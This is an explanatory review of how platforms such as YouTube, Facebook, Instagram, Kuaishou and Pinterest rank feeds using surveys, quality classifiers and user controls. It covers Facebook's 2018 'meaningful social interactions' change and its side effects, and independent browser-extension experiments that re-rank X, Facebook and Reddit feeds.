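In each case people gave better survey answers and also used the service a little more. This is encouraging, but companies mostly publish the systems they launch, and they are unlikely to launch one that loses users. Meta says every use of its survey model that it described raised its main retention measure. Such results can't show how often satisfaction and use conflict, or what would happen if a company weighted the survey so heavily that use fell.

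### Who answers, and what they think the question means

People who answer surveys differ from people who don't. Yu and colleagues found that some TikTok users were much more willing to respond than others, and built a second model to predict how likely each person was to submit an answer. They weighted each answer by one divided by that probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey reaches 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant ones. The keen users answer 20% of the time, and 60% of those who answer say they liked the video. Only 2% of the reluctant users answer, and 30% of those say they liked it. The raw share of "like" answers is 126 out of 220, or 57%. The correction counts each keen user's answer 5 times and each reluctant user's answer 50 times, which lowers the share to 45%, the same as a survey of everybody would have found.

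This works only if the few reluctant people who answer resemble the ones who don't. The result also depends heavily on a handful of people. If five of the 20 reluctant respondents tapped "like" when they meant the opposite, the corrected share would rise from 45% to 57.5%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may answer at random and leave the problem to future work.

The timing of the question also matters. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for at least seven seconds or half the video, so that they have seen enough to judge it. The survey therefore misses videos that people reject immediately.

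Wording can change the answers even more. Participants at the workshop had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so it doesn't distinguish a post that was somewhat worth seeing from one that was well worth seeing. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

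A prediction model may also work well for posts about cats and badly for posts about politics, or well for some users and badly for others. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they might need to collect extra answers where their models were weak.

The best-known benefit of a survey also involved political content. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The question doesn't mention accuracy, so the result suggests that users' judgements of value carry some information about quality. The test doesn't show that the survey would have the same effect on other content, and it was too short to show whether publishers would adapt.

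Platforms sometimes look for such correlations deliberately. Several at the workshop had tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers agreed with their existing quality metrics. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial intervention. A company can reasonably use a question that detects misinformation, but if it chose the question for that reason, it can't present the answers as independent evidence that users want misinformation removed.

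### Asking whether people will come back

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, take the opposite approach at Meta and choose a question for its link to retention. They ask users right after a video how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Unlike Kuaishou's questionnaire, this question can appear whether the user watched the video or skipped it. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. In separate surveys under the same conditions, they also collected 76,263 answers to "Was this video worth your time?" and 58,872 to the question about matching interests.

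They then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model based on each person's past four weeks of activity, her activity that day, her reaction to the video and some background facts was right 78% of the time. Adding her answer to the question about returning raised accuracy to 83%. For people with little history on the platform, it raised accuracy from 73% to 76%. Neither of the other two questions improved the predictions significantly.

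It is not very surprising that the question about returning worked, since it asks people almost exactly what the model has to predict, and Allcott and colleagues found that people predict their own use well. Bakhshi and colleagues have found a good early measure of retention, but as evidence of value it has the same weaknesses as retention. Someone who can't stop watching prank clips could truthfully answer that they are "very likely" to return.

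"Worth your time" may have failed because a single video makes hardly any difference to whether someone opens the app tomorrow, however good it was. It may also have failed because people return for reasons that have little to do with whether their time was well spent, as the experiments on habit and social pressure suggest. The data can't separate these explanations. But if the second is even partly right, a company that selects its survey questions by how well they predict retention will tend to discard the ones that measure value best. Platforms at the workshop did report that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though this depended on the wording and on how they defined retention.

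The companies also disagree about what makes a survey trustworthy. Li and colleagues support Kuaishou's questionnaire by showing that satisfied users watch and interact more than usual, and dissatisfied users less. Bakhshi and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that their question is valuable because the answers overlap so little with likes, shares and other behaviour. Both arguments have some force, since answers unrelated to behaviour might be noise and answers that matched it perfectly would add nothing. But neither check can show that people are right about what was good for them.

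To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the answer for every user and video, dropping the neutral answers. The new score adds one of two adjustments to the old one:

- If the predicted probability of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost.
- If the probability is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to how far below it falls.

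Videos between the two thresholds keep their old score. The thresholds were set so that 80% of the boosted videos would get a positive answer and 60% of the demoted ones a negative answer, so one boost in five and two demotions in five would still go to the wrong videos.

In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. If people average ten sessions a week, this is three extra sessions a week for every 1,000 users. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. The effect on sessions is tiny beside the five-point gain in prediction, partly because the prediction study used people's real answers, while the ranking relies on predicted ones. Answers may also depend more on the person than on the video. A user who says she'll return may be someone who always does, in which case showing her more videos like it won't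 make her return more often. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results don't establish any effect on long-term user value.

### Scoring the item without asking the viewer

A quality metric avoids the problem of who answers, because the score doesn't depend on the viewer. Some scores come directly from paid raters. Google gives its raters written guidelines for judging search results. Other scores come from simple rules or from classifiers, which are models that learn from the raters' labels and then score everything else. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used professional raters' scores for how far a post informs, connects or entertains. It has also used a website's "click gap", which draws on how much traffic the site gets from outside Facebook.

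Most platforms at the workshop gave such metrics substantial weight, and participants generally believed that using many of them raises retention in the long run. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than in the holdout group after three months.

A classifier can be accurate on average and still be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 posts are clickbait, and that a classifier flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other posts. It will flag 180 clickbait posts and 490 others, so only 27% of the flagged posts are clickbait. If the platform removes every flagged post, most of the posts it removes won't be clickbait. Slightly lowering the scores of flagged posts does less damage, which is one reason to use such predictions as a term in the ranking score.

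Raters and users may also mean different things by the same word. A harassment classifier learns what outside raters would call harassment. A message from a former partner may look harmless to raters but frighten the recipient, while affectionate insults between friends may look like harassment. Cunningham and colleagues list this kind of missing context, along with inaccuracy and differences in definition, among the reasons classifiers don't capture people's experience of harassment.

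Some workshop participants expected language models to take over part of the raters' work, especially finding posts that break the rules, because the models would be cheaper and faster. Cunningham and colleagues call that discussion speculative. Outside researchers, including Milli and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues, have used language models for similar labelling.

Cheap labels would let a platform score every post and change its definition of quality without retraining a large staff, but the platform would still have to choose the definition. A language model that agrees with human raters applies their standard, including any flaws in it. Its mistakes may also be harder to average out. If three raters make mistakes for different reasons, their majority judgment of a post may still be right, but one model that misreads a dialect or a kind of joke will probably do so everywhere. Participants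 also left open how far humans should stay involved in decisions about individual posts.

### What people do when they have a choice

User controls seem to be the most respectful way to find out what people want, but few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users use any control except following accounts. In 2022, between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. According to internal Meta documents from the same year, young users rarely change their settings and find it "overwhelming" to try to change their notifications.

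Low use of a setting doesn't mean that people are happy with the default. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a lawsuit by the state of Massachusetts, compares two ways of letting people hide the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72% did, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden.

If the two groups were alike, these figures suggest that about 65% of people cared enough about seeing the counts to turn them back on, and under 1% cared enough about hiding them to change the setting. The remaining 34% or so kept the company's default, whichever it was. Their setting reveals almost nothing about their preferences, so the 35% who left the counts hidden did not necessarily want them hidden. The 65% also show that people will use a control when they notice a change they dislike and can easily reverse it. One platform at the workshop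 increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons.

As with surveys, a small amount of deliberate feedback can improve the feed for many people who never give any, if a model learns from it. In 2022, Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about once for every 200 positive ones. It then trained a model to predict who would dislike a post, using light feedback such as clicks on the X in a post's corner, and added the prediction to the ranking. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and answers on whether a post led to useful political discussion improved by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%.

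When people's feedback affects what others see, they also have a reason to abuse it. A 2019 study found that Twitter users reported and dismissed posts to help their own account or a cause. Random surveys are harder to exploit because people can't choose to receive them. Some platforms limit how much such feedback can count in other people's feeds, or use trust scores to let reliable users' reports take effect immediately while other reports wait for a human reviewer.

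Instagram is now trying to get more people to use controls. In December 2025 it launched "Your Algorithm" in the Reels tab (Leib and Dunn, 2025, *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature*). The feature lists the topics Instagram has inferred a user is interested in, and she can add topics or ask for fewer videos about some of them. *Instagram expands Reels algorithm controls to all English-speaking users* (The Keyword) reports that Instagram uses these choices to rank later videos, and that at the start of 2026 it also invited people to name three interests they wanted to see more of that year. Instagram extended the feature to recommendations in the main feed in June. *Instagram adds new feature letting users personalize their feed algorithm* (Gülen, 2026) quotes Adam Mosseri's view that meaningful control also serves the company's interests.

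Later that month Mosseri showed prototypes that would open the feature with a pull-down gesture in the feed or a swipe on a video, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). The workshop's experience suggests this could raise use considerably. Social Media Today predicts that people will say they want such customisation and then not use it, because they really want convenience. That is an opinion, but the low use of most earlier controls supports it.

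Even if many people adopt it, "Your Algorithm" will measure only part of what they value. Its initial list of topics is based on what a user has watched, so it may include topics she was merely hooked on. She can remove those, but she can't easily use a list of topics to ask for calmer videos about football, or for a feed that is easier to put down. A language model could accept such requests in ordinary sentences. Participants at the workshop liked the idea but doubted that people who ignore buttons would write out requests, and they were unsure how the model would get enough information about each post to carry them out.

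### Asking about the whole experience

These measures of single items can't detect a harm that builds up over many posts that each seem fine. Platforms use user-level surveys to detect such harms. YouTube has asked people what was wrong with their homepage that day, with options such as too many clickbait videos or too few new topics. Meta ran an ongoing survey, TRIPS, that asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days.

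*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) describes a smaller example, POPROX, a research platform that recommends news articles to volunteers. The platform surveys them repeatedly, partly to hear from "passive" users whose clicks reveal little, and keeps the surveys short by using a single question for each thing being measured. Even so, its researchers are considering whether they need to offer incentives for answering.

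Ranking changes often affect people's reports of specific experiences. If a platform demotes nudity more heavily, fewer people report seeing it. In 2020, Instagram found that its recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common. When Instagram hid like counts in an experiment, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%.

The same experiment had no effect on general well-being, which is typical. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Usually only the largest platforms can detect effects this small. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change, with a comparison group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in well-being. Satisfaction with the platform is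 almost as hard to move. Facebook's staff described such measures as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions.

Platforms may still affect these outcomes. A change of 0.05 standard deviations is small for one person but not necessarily for a population. A drop of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 48th. But suppose that 10% of a platform's 100 million users have well-being low enough to worry a doctor. If everybody's well-being fell by 0.05 standard deviations, that share would rise to about 10.9%, or roughly 900,000 more people.

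An average can also hide serious harm to a few people, such as those with eating disorders who see dieting videos. If a change lowers well-being by half a standard deviation for 5% of users and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by only 0.025 standard deviations. Several platforms said they often see large differences between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users, though others thought such differences were rare.

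Some effects would not appear in these experiments however many people took part. Like other product tests, they don't measure how publishers respond to a change in ranking, and many publishers say they do respond. If a platform rewards angry headlines and newspapers write more of them, people in both groups will read angrier newspapers, and the experiment will show no difference. Experiments that last a few months also can't measure the effects of ten years of use. Because both groups usually stay on the platform, comparing two rankings provides very little evidence about whether people would be better off without it.

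None of this is evidence that the hidden effects exist. The null results do show that a new ranking formula is unlikely to make the average user noticeably happier or less hostile within a few months, so a company that judges its new objective by such a survey will probably conclude that the objective has failed.

One platform at the workshop advised that "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, for example, but raising well-being in general is very hard. Another recommended testing larger changes and asking people about their last session, which is a broader question than one about a single video but more closely tied to the feed than one about their life. A platform can also look at the people most at risk instead of the average user. In 2021, researchers working on YouTube's recommender described a change designed to reduce how much "unhealthy"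 content reached the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

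## What happened when platforms changed what they optimise?

In 2011, YouTube's staff realised that clicks were misleading them. *On YouTube's recommendation system* gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommended video is another fan talking. She clicks several times before she sees any tennis, and a system that counts clicks treats each one as a success.

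### From clicks to watch time to satisfaction

YouTube started using watch time in its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Views should fall if such a change works, because someone who finds the video they want on the first click instead of the fourth produces one view instead of four. YouTube kept the change because it believed viewers were getting more value. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's report that retention later rose, but they give no figure. The 20% figure also seems to come from comparing views before and after the change, not two random groups of users, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

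Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people can spend time on videos they don't value. Cristos Goodrow, who works on YouTube's recommendations and wrote the company's account, admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To account for this, YouTube began asking people to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos people rate four or five, which it calls "valued watchtime", and it predicts the ratings of everyone it doesn't ask.

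In an invented example, a viewer would watch one video for 20 minutes and another for 10, with a 30% chance of giving the first at least four stars and an 80% chance for the second. The first video has the longer watch time, but its expected valued watch time is 6 minutes, compared with 8 for the second. Arab News reported that YouTube also used its survey to promote videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently. The company hoped to prevent the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing.

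Survey answers were also an imperfect goal because, as Goodrow points out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. He says that such "borderline" videos satisfy only a very small portion of viewers, but a personalised system is good at finding those viewers. YouTube therefore demotes these videos even when viewers are satisfied with them. Human raters judge whether videos are misleading or potentially harmful, and a classifier trained on their judgements flags which videos to demote. After this began in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. This is good evidence that demotion reduces viewing of the videos it targets, though it doesn't show what people watched instead or whether they preferred it.

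Goodrow said in 2021 that satisfaction was the system's most important aim after responsibility (Tubefilter, 2021). The Mozilla Foundation disputes such claims and says the evidence suggests YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because YouTube says its system follows no set formula. An undated information sheet, *How YouTube recommends videos*, lists clicks and viewing time alongside likes and surveys. The model YouTube described for Shorts in 2026 infers value from behaviour. The company seems to have added satisfaction to its older measures without abandoning them.

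### Effects that reverse after the test ends

By 2015, three years after YouTube adopted watch time, its staff were noticing sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's home pages. They began to demote these videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but the loss later became a gain, which Goodrow puts at 0.5% over two and a half months. If both figures come from the same experiment, the effect turned positive between the third week and about the eleventh.

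When Facebook experimentally removed some quality terms from its ranking, activity showed a gain after one month but a loss after two years. Turning off the terms against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements had the largest effect. The experiment tested the effect of giving engagement more influence by removing terms that compete with it. It did not test replacing one objective with another, since the ranking still included predicted engagement.

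A made-up example shows how the two results can fit together. Suppose clickbait raises the number of posts people view per visit by 0.5%, but makes them visit 0.05% less often each month than the month before. After one month, total views are up by about 0.45%. The two effects cancel after ten months, and after two years views are down by about 0.7%. The rise in views per visit appears on the first day, but the monthly fall in visits is far too small for a two-week test to detect.

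The experiment may also have underestimated the long-run damage from removing quality terms. Publishers were still writing for the great majority of users, whose feeds demoted clickbait. If Facebook had removed the terms for everyone, publishers would have had more reason to produce clickbait, and users would have seen more of it than the test group did.

These two cases show that a short test can be wrong about whether a change increases or reduces use, so a company that relies on short tests will sometimes reject changes that would have increased it. They don't show that a loss in a short test usually turns into a gain. People retell them because the result reversed. If a quality change reduced use by 0.5% after three weeks and still by 0.5% after three months, the company would have little reason to publish the result, and others would have little reason to retell it.

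Notifications involve a similar choice between an immediate response and a lasting effect. Instagram used to rely on a model of how likely people were to click on each notification. Meta (2022) describes replacing it with a model of how much difference the notification would make. For example, one person might have a 40% chance of clicking but would open the app anyway, while another has a 10% chance but would otherwise stay away. The old model would favour the first person, and the new one would favour the second. With the new model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

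Some of the notifications it had been sending were therefore useless even by the company's own standard. Meta also says the change improved people's experience of the app, plausibly, since few people enjoy extra interruptions. But the new model is still designed to influence what people do on Instagram, and it could target someone who is trying to stay away, since a notification would make the most difference to her. On Facebook, Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists separate predictions of whether a user wants a notification and whether she will open the app after receiving it. A notification that scores badly on the first prediction can easily score well on the second.

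### Facebook rewards conversation

When Facebook made its largest published change of objective, by contrast, the company's main measures improved early and the problems took longer to appear. Much of what outsiders know about the change comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to Congress and that journalists later obtained.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The stated reason was users' well-being. *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health* (Morris, 2017) reported that, a month earlier, two of the company's social scientists had acknowledged that passively consuming content on Facebook could harm people's mood, while interacting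 with close friends could improve their well-being. Zuckerberg said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

Facebook also had a less public reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found that staff feared users might eventually leave, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. The two reasons are compatible, but a measure designed to bring back comments won't necessarily make people feel better.

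Facebook had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should be worth. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes how staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Staff also examined experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. Staff settled on the following point values for the first half of 2018.

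| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values for likes and significant comments, but different ones for event replies. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

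By these rules, a stranger's five-word insult would earn 9 points, as many as nine likes between close friends if those likes kept their full value. People surveyed had cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, but the formula's points for different types varied by a factor of 30, while its multipliers for closeness varied by a factor of about three. Many people also put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw it as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends, yet Facebook gave even a bare reshare five times as many points as a like. The survey doesn't support these weights, though staff may have had good reasons for them, since they wanted people to post more as well as feel more connected.

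### What the change did for Facebook and its users

The change was good for the business, at least at first. Tests in August 2018 found that it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. According to an internal research note that Metz describes, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds also went up, but Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform went down. The two accounts may rely on different measures, since people could spend more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, or the effect may have changed over the year.

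Facebook's emphasis on meaningful social interactions (MSI) raised daily use in 2018, but not everywhere. In April, the company found that it was reducing daily use among people with Android phones in India. By the end of September, it had chosen 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and recommended video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase the number of sessions, and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

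There is much less evidence that users benefited. In a 2018 test against a holdout group, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. If 20% of users had given that answer before, 20.1% would give it afterwards, or one more person in every thousand. Other measures of satisfaction and relevance barely changed, and the survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being, which Zuckerberg had said he wanted to improve. In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many felt their feeds had got worse.

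Part of the original idea held up. According to an internal memo cited by Hagey and Horwitz, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. A formula that rewarded closeness and gave less weight to comments and reshares might have kept this benefit. Facebook had tested different strengths of the formula before launch, but Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts told Metz that such a change would need "thousands of different ways of testing it".

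### Publishers and parties learn the new formula

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed Facebook to complain that the new ranking rewarded his company's most divisive work. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of which criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience, and Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

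BuzzFeed had a motive to complain, because its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. But a Facebook researcher who investigated that November found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and websites. This is only a correlation, and provocative articles might attract both clicks and angry comments. Even so, the pattern would give publishers a reason to write provocative articles, and the researcher warned that some would.

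Political parties told Facebook that they had already adapted to the new ranking. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have a motive to blame an algorithm for their attacks. But similar complaints from several countries, made to the company that could fix the problem, are reasonably good evidence that the incentive was real.

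It also makes the well-being survey harder to interpret. If Polish parties' posts became more negative for everyone, people in the holdout group saw them too, so comparing the two groups could not reveal any harm those posts did.

Evidence from outside Facebook is consistent with this, though less direct. Nieman Lab (2019) reported that a year after the change, engagement had risen, divisive subjects did well and angry reactions dominated many pages, but accepted that this might have happened anyway. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) used posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. It predicted from earlier trends what share of posts would have been political without the MSI change. The actual share was 15.5% higher than predicted in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth. These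 are relative increases, so a predicted share of 16% would mean an actual share of about 18.5% in the first year.

The number of political posts hardly changed, so their share must have risen because there were fewer posts about everything else. Zaman and colleagues think Facebook filtered out non-political posts that attracted little engagement, while political posts survived because people argue about them. But their data record what pages published, not what Facebook showed people. Pages about cooking or pets may instead have adapted by posting less often once fewer people saw their posts. The four-year estimate is also uncertain because the period includes a pandemic and a presidential election, and Zaman and colleagues advise treating their results as evidence of the effect's direction, not its exact size.

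Facebook defended the change in a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. The memo said that research on well-being had driven the decision, that American polarisation had been growing for decades before social media, and that polarisation had fallen in some countries where social media was popular. These are good reasons to doubt that one ranking change divided a country, but they don't answer the narrower complaint from publishers and political parties that the formula rewarded them for being more negative.

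### Repairing the formula

Facebook's staff proposed fixes from 2019 onwards. One was to reduce the effect of "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, doing this for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

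The team then asked to extend it to other subjects. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposal, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to improve people's relationships and well-being, but within about two years the company was treating it as a goal in itself and using it to judge attempts to fix the problems it had caused.

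Smaller repairs followed. Around October 2020, Facebook planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. It also cut the value of an angry reaction from 1.5 points to zero. The value had started at 5, the same as every other reaction emoji. Staff considered 0.5 but chose zero after asking the communications department which would be "more externally defendable". Public relations partly determined even this small choice, which is a reason for caution when a platform presents its weights as the result of research.

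In 2021 Facebook went further and stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the feed's ranking, said the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Zaman and colleagues found that the number of political posts from the pages in their data then fell by only about half a per cent, and the share of posts that were political did not change significantly. Publishers seem to have adapted much less to this change than to the one in 2018, at least in how much they wrote about politics. Although publishers kept posting about politics, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) argues that Facebook's later changes made news less visible to users.

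Facebook still ranks largely by what people do. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), Facebook infers interests from what users like, comment on and watch, and now also lets them describe in their own words what they want more or less of. Social Media Today reports that Meta described its improvements to Facebook's ranking at the end of 2025 mainly in terms of views, which rose by 7%, and time spent watching video. In 2018, Adam Mosseri, who then ran the feed, said Facebook was slightly overvaluing time.

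### Pinterest's surveys

Pinterest has argued more openly than most companies for ranking by something besides engagement. According to Search Engine Land, its two main sources of non-engagement signals are in-app surveys and independent judgements of content quality. Pinterest also lets users choose a preferred body type, hair pattern or skin tone, and shows them more matching images. It published a guide to using such signals for other platforms with the University of California, Berkeley, and the Integrity Institute. The guide covers emotional well-being and retention.

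The guide offers advice but doesn't test Pinterest's own survey-based ranking, and the detailed results Pinterest has published concern behaviour. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that recommends images people are likely to save and come back to. In a live test, people saved 0.94% more images and spent 0.39% more time in the app, and the number of active users rose by 0.1%. Pinterest didn't ask users in the test whether they were more satisfied, so the results can't show what its surveys add.

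Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom worked at Pinterest, wrote in 2024 that they knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, although several platforms had told them privately that it could. Facebook Reels and Kuaishou have since reported small gains in use from survey-based ranking. We can't predict from these tests what will happen once creators learn which videos get good survey answers.

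## What have independent tests of other objectives found?

Companies choose which of their tests to publish, so outside researchers have started re-ranking people's feeds without the platforms' help. They recruit volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can change a web page before the user sees it.

### Re-ranking a feed from outside

When a volunteer opens X, a browser extension intercepts the batch of posts that X sends and passes their text to the researchers' server. There, a language model or a simpler classifier scores each post, and the volunteer sees the posts in the new order the server sends back. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the 2026 experiment by Stray and colleagues, the server took half a second to return every feed, including the control group's unchanged feeds. Without this equal delay, people might have left a reranked feed because it was slower,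 whatever its ranking.

This method captures only part of what would happen if a platform changed its objective. It works only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones. Stray and colleagues accepted only people who said that at least 30% of their use was on a desktop computer, but these people still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

Like the platforms' own tests, a test run through an extension doesn't measure how creators would respond or any effects that spread between users. Stray and colleagues expect both to make a platform-wide change work better than their test. They may be right, but political parties said they responded to Facebook's 2018 ranking change with more attacks.

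These experiments also do not fully replace engagement as the objective. An extension typically re-orders about 50 posts that the platform has already chosen from thousands, largely by predicted engagement. If the extension only changes the order, a user who scrolls through the whole batch sees the same posts as before.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to test one narrow change on X. *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarisation means disliking the other party and its supporters, usually in comparison with one's own.

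The researchers used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About 11% of the posts participants saw at the start met this standard.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the study. It began with three days of ordinary feeds, followed by a week of altered ones. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half of the participants. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. Everyone then rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

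People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The first has a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. But chance is a less likely explanation when two separate experiments find effects in opposite directions, as predicted. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which means few can have guessed what answer the researchers expected.

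The change also seems to have made the feed more pleasant. When asked in the feed how they felt, people shown fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team deliberately removed no posts because doing so might have raised concerns about censorship.

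Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect would be small, but the figures in their 2024 preprint don't justify that much confidence. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group (38% lower), and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96% (16% lower). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance, but the experiment also can't rule out losses that a company would consider very serious.

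### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested a wider set of changes, for longer and on more people. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, judged by a panel of academics, and tested three of the entries. They also tested two algorithms of their own, based on Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw partly funded those two arms of the experiment.

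The five rankings worked as follows:

- **Uprank Bridging** ordered posts and comments by the average of six Perspective scores, including compassion, curiosity, respect and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same average but subtracted half of a score for fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage, and half of a score for toxicity, insults and threats.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
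- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradict party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing scepticism about immigration.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets, up to 15% of the feed, matched to topics the user had seen before.

The first two rankings can produce quite different feeds. Suppose a moving but furious personal story scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for outrage and similar rhetoric, and 0.3 for toxicity, while a calm explanation scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The first ranking puts the furious story ahead, 0.6 to 0.5, but the second puts the calm explanation ahead, 0.4 to 0.2.

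The final sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one of the five rankings or to a control group, on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants answered a survey when they joined, and again just before the presidential election and just before the January inauguration. By the last survey, they had used the new feeds for 3 to 4.5 months.

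The table shows effects compared with the control group. Time is in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
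| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
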